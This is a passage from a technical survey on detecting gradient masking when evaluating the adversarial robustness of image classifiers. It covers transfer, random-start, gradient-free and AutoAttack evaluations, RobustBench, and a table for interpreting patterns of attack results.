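One step therefore achieves 11% of the available loss, not much more than the 7% on v3adv. But there is no gradient masking here, because an attacker who follows the gradients in short steps reaches the point of highest loss. R+FGSM with α = 0.5 gains 0.75 on average over its four possible starts, so it beats FGSM here too.

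Real networks behave similarly. Even without adversarial training, Inception v3 makes far more errors under Iter-LL than under Step-LL. A gap between attacks is evidence of masking only when it is much larger than the gap on an undefended network of the same architecture, as it was for Step-LL and R+Step-LL on v3adv. Short multi-step attacks can also make a network look robust when it isn't, as when a collapsed network still had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD.

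### White-box against transfer attacks

A white-box attacker can always use a transfer attack, so if a transfer attack does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples. The pixel-encoding defence in the table had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack in its original evaluation, but only 67% on images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network, which was enough on its own to cast doubt on the 80% figure.

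We learn much less when a transfer attack fails, though. The winner of the NIPS 2017 competition passed images through a denoiser before classifying them. Uesato and colleagues attacked the classifier without the denoiser, transferred the images to the full system, and measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. The full system was differentiable, so they could also use its gradients. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

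Carlini and colleagues recommend making the transfer test harder to pass by using source networks as similar as possible to the target, and images that fool several sources at once. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images. Any image on which only the black-box attack succeeds is worth examining.

### Random starts, more steps and a different loss

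If a random start makes an attack much stronger, the gradient at the original image was a poor guide. Carlini and colleagues advise trying random starts at least once, and cite earlier work that found ten or more starting points useful. They also note that I-FGSM and PGD are nearly the same attack apart from the random start, so running both adds little variety. A network can learn to withstand a single-step attack with a random start and still fail against PGD, as the MNIST network trained on R+FGSM did.

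More steps are a check on whether the attack has finished. If doubling their number fools more images, it hadn't. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they know of a case that needed a million. But an attack can also converge in the wrong place, and the usual loss function can cause this. Write $z_i$ for the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability it derives from the scores. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

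$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is extremely confident, the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, and the whole gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any of the network's decisions.

A network can mask its gradients and still be fairly robust, so evidence of masking doesn't by itself show that it has no robustness. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and others and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Their improved version of PGD left 79.67% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. All their attacks together left 40.22%.

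### Larger budgets

Accuracy under attack should fall as the perturbation budget ε grows, and eventually reach zero. With ε = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy above chance at this budget means the attack is failing, and it is probably failing at smaller budgets too.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on machine learning and voting, reports that one small residual network kept 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image, and attributes this to gradient masking. The paper also counts FGSM among the masked attacks, although it reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. At that budget, a single step turns every pixel with a non-zero gradient fully black or fully white, so FGSM's success has little to do with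 small perturbations. Accuracy should fall to zero at the largest budget, but this alone does not rule out gradient masking.

### Attacks that don't use gradients

Random sampling is the simplest alternative. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points in the box. If any of them fools the network when a gradient attack can't, that suggests gradient masking. Random noise is such a weak attack, however, that its failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

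Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, the attack that later exposed masked gradients on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker draws $n$ random patterns $v_i$ of +1s and −1s, moves the image a distance δ along each pattern and the same distance against it, and averages the differences in the loss:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta v_i) - L(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i.$$

The attacker then steps along $\hat{g}$, returns to the box if necessary, and repeats. A gradient describes the loss only in an infinitely small region around the image. SPSA measures the loss at a distance δ from the image, so a small kink around the image affects it less. SPSA also works when there is no gradient. Against a defence that compresses images as JPEGs, it reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 15% under a transfer attack.

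A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. Together with the results of Athalye and colleagues, this is good evidence that PGD training hadn't masked the network's gradients.

The test can wrongly suggest that a network isn't robust. On an MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 0.3, the best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 94.88%, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 93.97%. The gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but few others could remain, because the network was proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy under any attack at that ε. Gradient-free attacks can also miss many adversarial examples, especially when the network makes random choices, as Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019.

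### Proof

Attacks can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy, so limiting how much masking could explain also requires a proof, which gives a lower limit. On that MNIST network, the proven limit was 93.32% and accuracy under all the attacks together was 93.96%. The true figure lies between the two, so masking can account for at most 0.64 points.

Such tight bounds are rare. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that provable lower bounds on robustness are often much too low, particularly for networks that weren't trained to be provable, so a poor certificate isn't evidence that a network is vulnerable. A proof also covers only the images and the perturbation budget that were checked. For instance, the exact verification of an MNIST network trained with RS-FGSM went up to only a third of the training budget. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers care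 about robustness on images nobody has checked yet.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, because someone still had to choose the loss, the step size and the number of steps for each defence. AutoAttack fixes all these choices in advance for each of its four attacks:

| Attack | Method | Weakness of ordinary PGD that it addresses |
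|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, 100 steps | a badly chosen step size |
| APGD-T | the same with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | gradients that vanish when the network is confident |
| FAB-T | a search for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class | reliance on maximising a loss |
| Square | random search, 5,000 queries | reliance on gradients |

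APGD starts with steps of 2ε, which quickly explore the box. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. The second loss is the difference of logits ratio,

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't defeat it by being overconfident. APGD-T uses a version of this loss for a chosen wrong class.

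In a comparison of attacks on 43 networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under a good version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which sets its step size automatically. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%.

An ensemble is useful because each attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On its worst network, APGD-CE left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB-T and just under 12 for APGD-T. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published networks without random components, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. No single attack with fixed settings had done that, and researchers could now compare defences without tuning an attack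 for each one.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack is reliable against them. They also show a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. A network with a reported accuracy of 52.4% prompted this warning. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 18.50%, and running Square from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. For such cases they ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

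### A front end that fools the standard attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built networks that appear highly robust but are not. They placed a small convolutional network, originally designed to remove noise, in front of an image classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on PGD images for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end is differentiable, has no random components, and includes a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. It changes images so little that clean accuracy stays the same.

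They also tested random ensembles, in which one of three networks answers each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier. The PGD attack used 50 steps and five random restarts. The adaptive attack also used PGD, but left the front end out of the gradient computation.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
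| Ordinary classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| With a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of ordinary classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD. Square compares outputs before and after a change to the image, so it fails when the network is chosen at random, because the two outputs may come from different networks. With both components, accuracy was still 70% after AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomised networks followed by Square. Boytsov and colleagues also tried PGD with gradients estimated from outputs, which left 64%.

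The results are even more misleading if the classifier has had some adversarial training. With training at ε = 2/255, a random ensemble with front ends kept 90.8% accuracy under the AutoAttack attacks, but only 18.2% on adversarial images made against the classifier without its front end. Square, a gradient-free attack, succeeded on less than 2% of the images after the gradient attacks had finished, so comparing gradient and gradient-free attacks would give little reason to suspect gradient masking.

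RobustBench would reject these ensembles because they are random, but the single networks satisfy its rules. One of them, with the same adversarial training, kept 92.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, 41.0% after Square, and 15.2% under the transfer attack. AutoAttack would show its warning because Square lowered accuracy so much, but its final figure would still be 26 points too high. Larger budgets also revealed the masking, since accuracy fell only slowly as ε grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1.

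### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents it as a response to the 2019 checklist. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that hidden gradients are unlikely to inflate its AutoAttack results, because Square doesn't need gradients. This argument is reasonable for most networks without random components, but the front-end network with 41.0% accuracy is a counterexample.

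Critics also object to the perturbation budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognise nearly all AutoAttack images at a budget of 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the objection but still calls AutoAttack an important benchmark. Easy detection would matter to a real attacker, but it is irrelevant to whether a network masks its gradients.

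Defences that process the image before classifying it still need to be assessed individually. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image first. Under adaptive attacks, one compressor's accuracy collapsed, while that of another, which produces more realistic images, fell only slightly. Against the second, PGD with the true gradients was the best or nearly the best attack, as expected without masking, except at 16/255, where an approximate gradient sometimes worked better. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, lists gradient masking as "still evolving". It finds no single procedure that handles deterministic and random systems, models with several kinds of input, and AI agents.

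### What a pattern of results means

In the table, an attack succeeds if the network misclassifies many more images under the attack than without it. Whether or not the network masks its gradients, its robust accuracy is at most its lowest accuracy under any attack tried within the perturbation budget.

| Result | Gradient masking | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM fails, R+FGSM succeeds, and the random step helps far less on an undefended network | Likely, close to the image | Much lower than FGSM suggests |
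| FGSM fails, R+FGSM succeeds, and the random step helps about as much on an undefended network | Not shown, since ordinary curvature would explain it | Much lower than FGSM suggests |
| FGSM and R+FGSM fail, PGD succeeds | Undecided between masking, curvature and overfitting to one-step attacks; a transfer test can help | Little or none |
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | Possible, but check the step size and the code first | At most the accuracy under the one-step attack |
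| PGD fails with cross-entropy and succeeds with the DLR loss | Yes, for cross-entropy | Use the lower figure, which may still be substantial |
| White-box attacks fail, and a transfer or gradient-free attack succeeds | Strong evidence | Much lower than the white-box attacks suggest |
| A gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks by a point or two | Some, perhaps slight | May be real; add restarts and an adaptive attack |
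| Accuracy stays well above zero with an unlimited budget | Likely, unless the attack has a fault | Unknown; results at smaller budgets are unreliable |
| All standard attacks fail on a network with random components or a front end | Undecided | Unknown until an adaptive attack has also failed |
| Accuracy falls gradually as attacks get stronger, and transfer and gradient-free attacks do worse than PGD | No sign of it | Probably close to the lowest accuracy found |
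| A proof covers the full budget | No longer matters for the result | Real, for the images in the proof |
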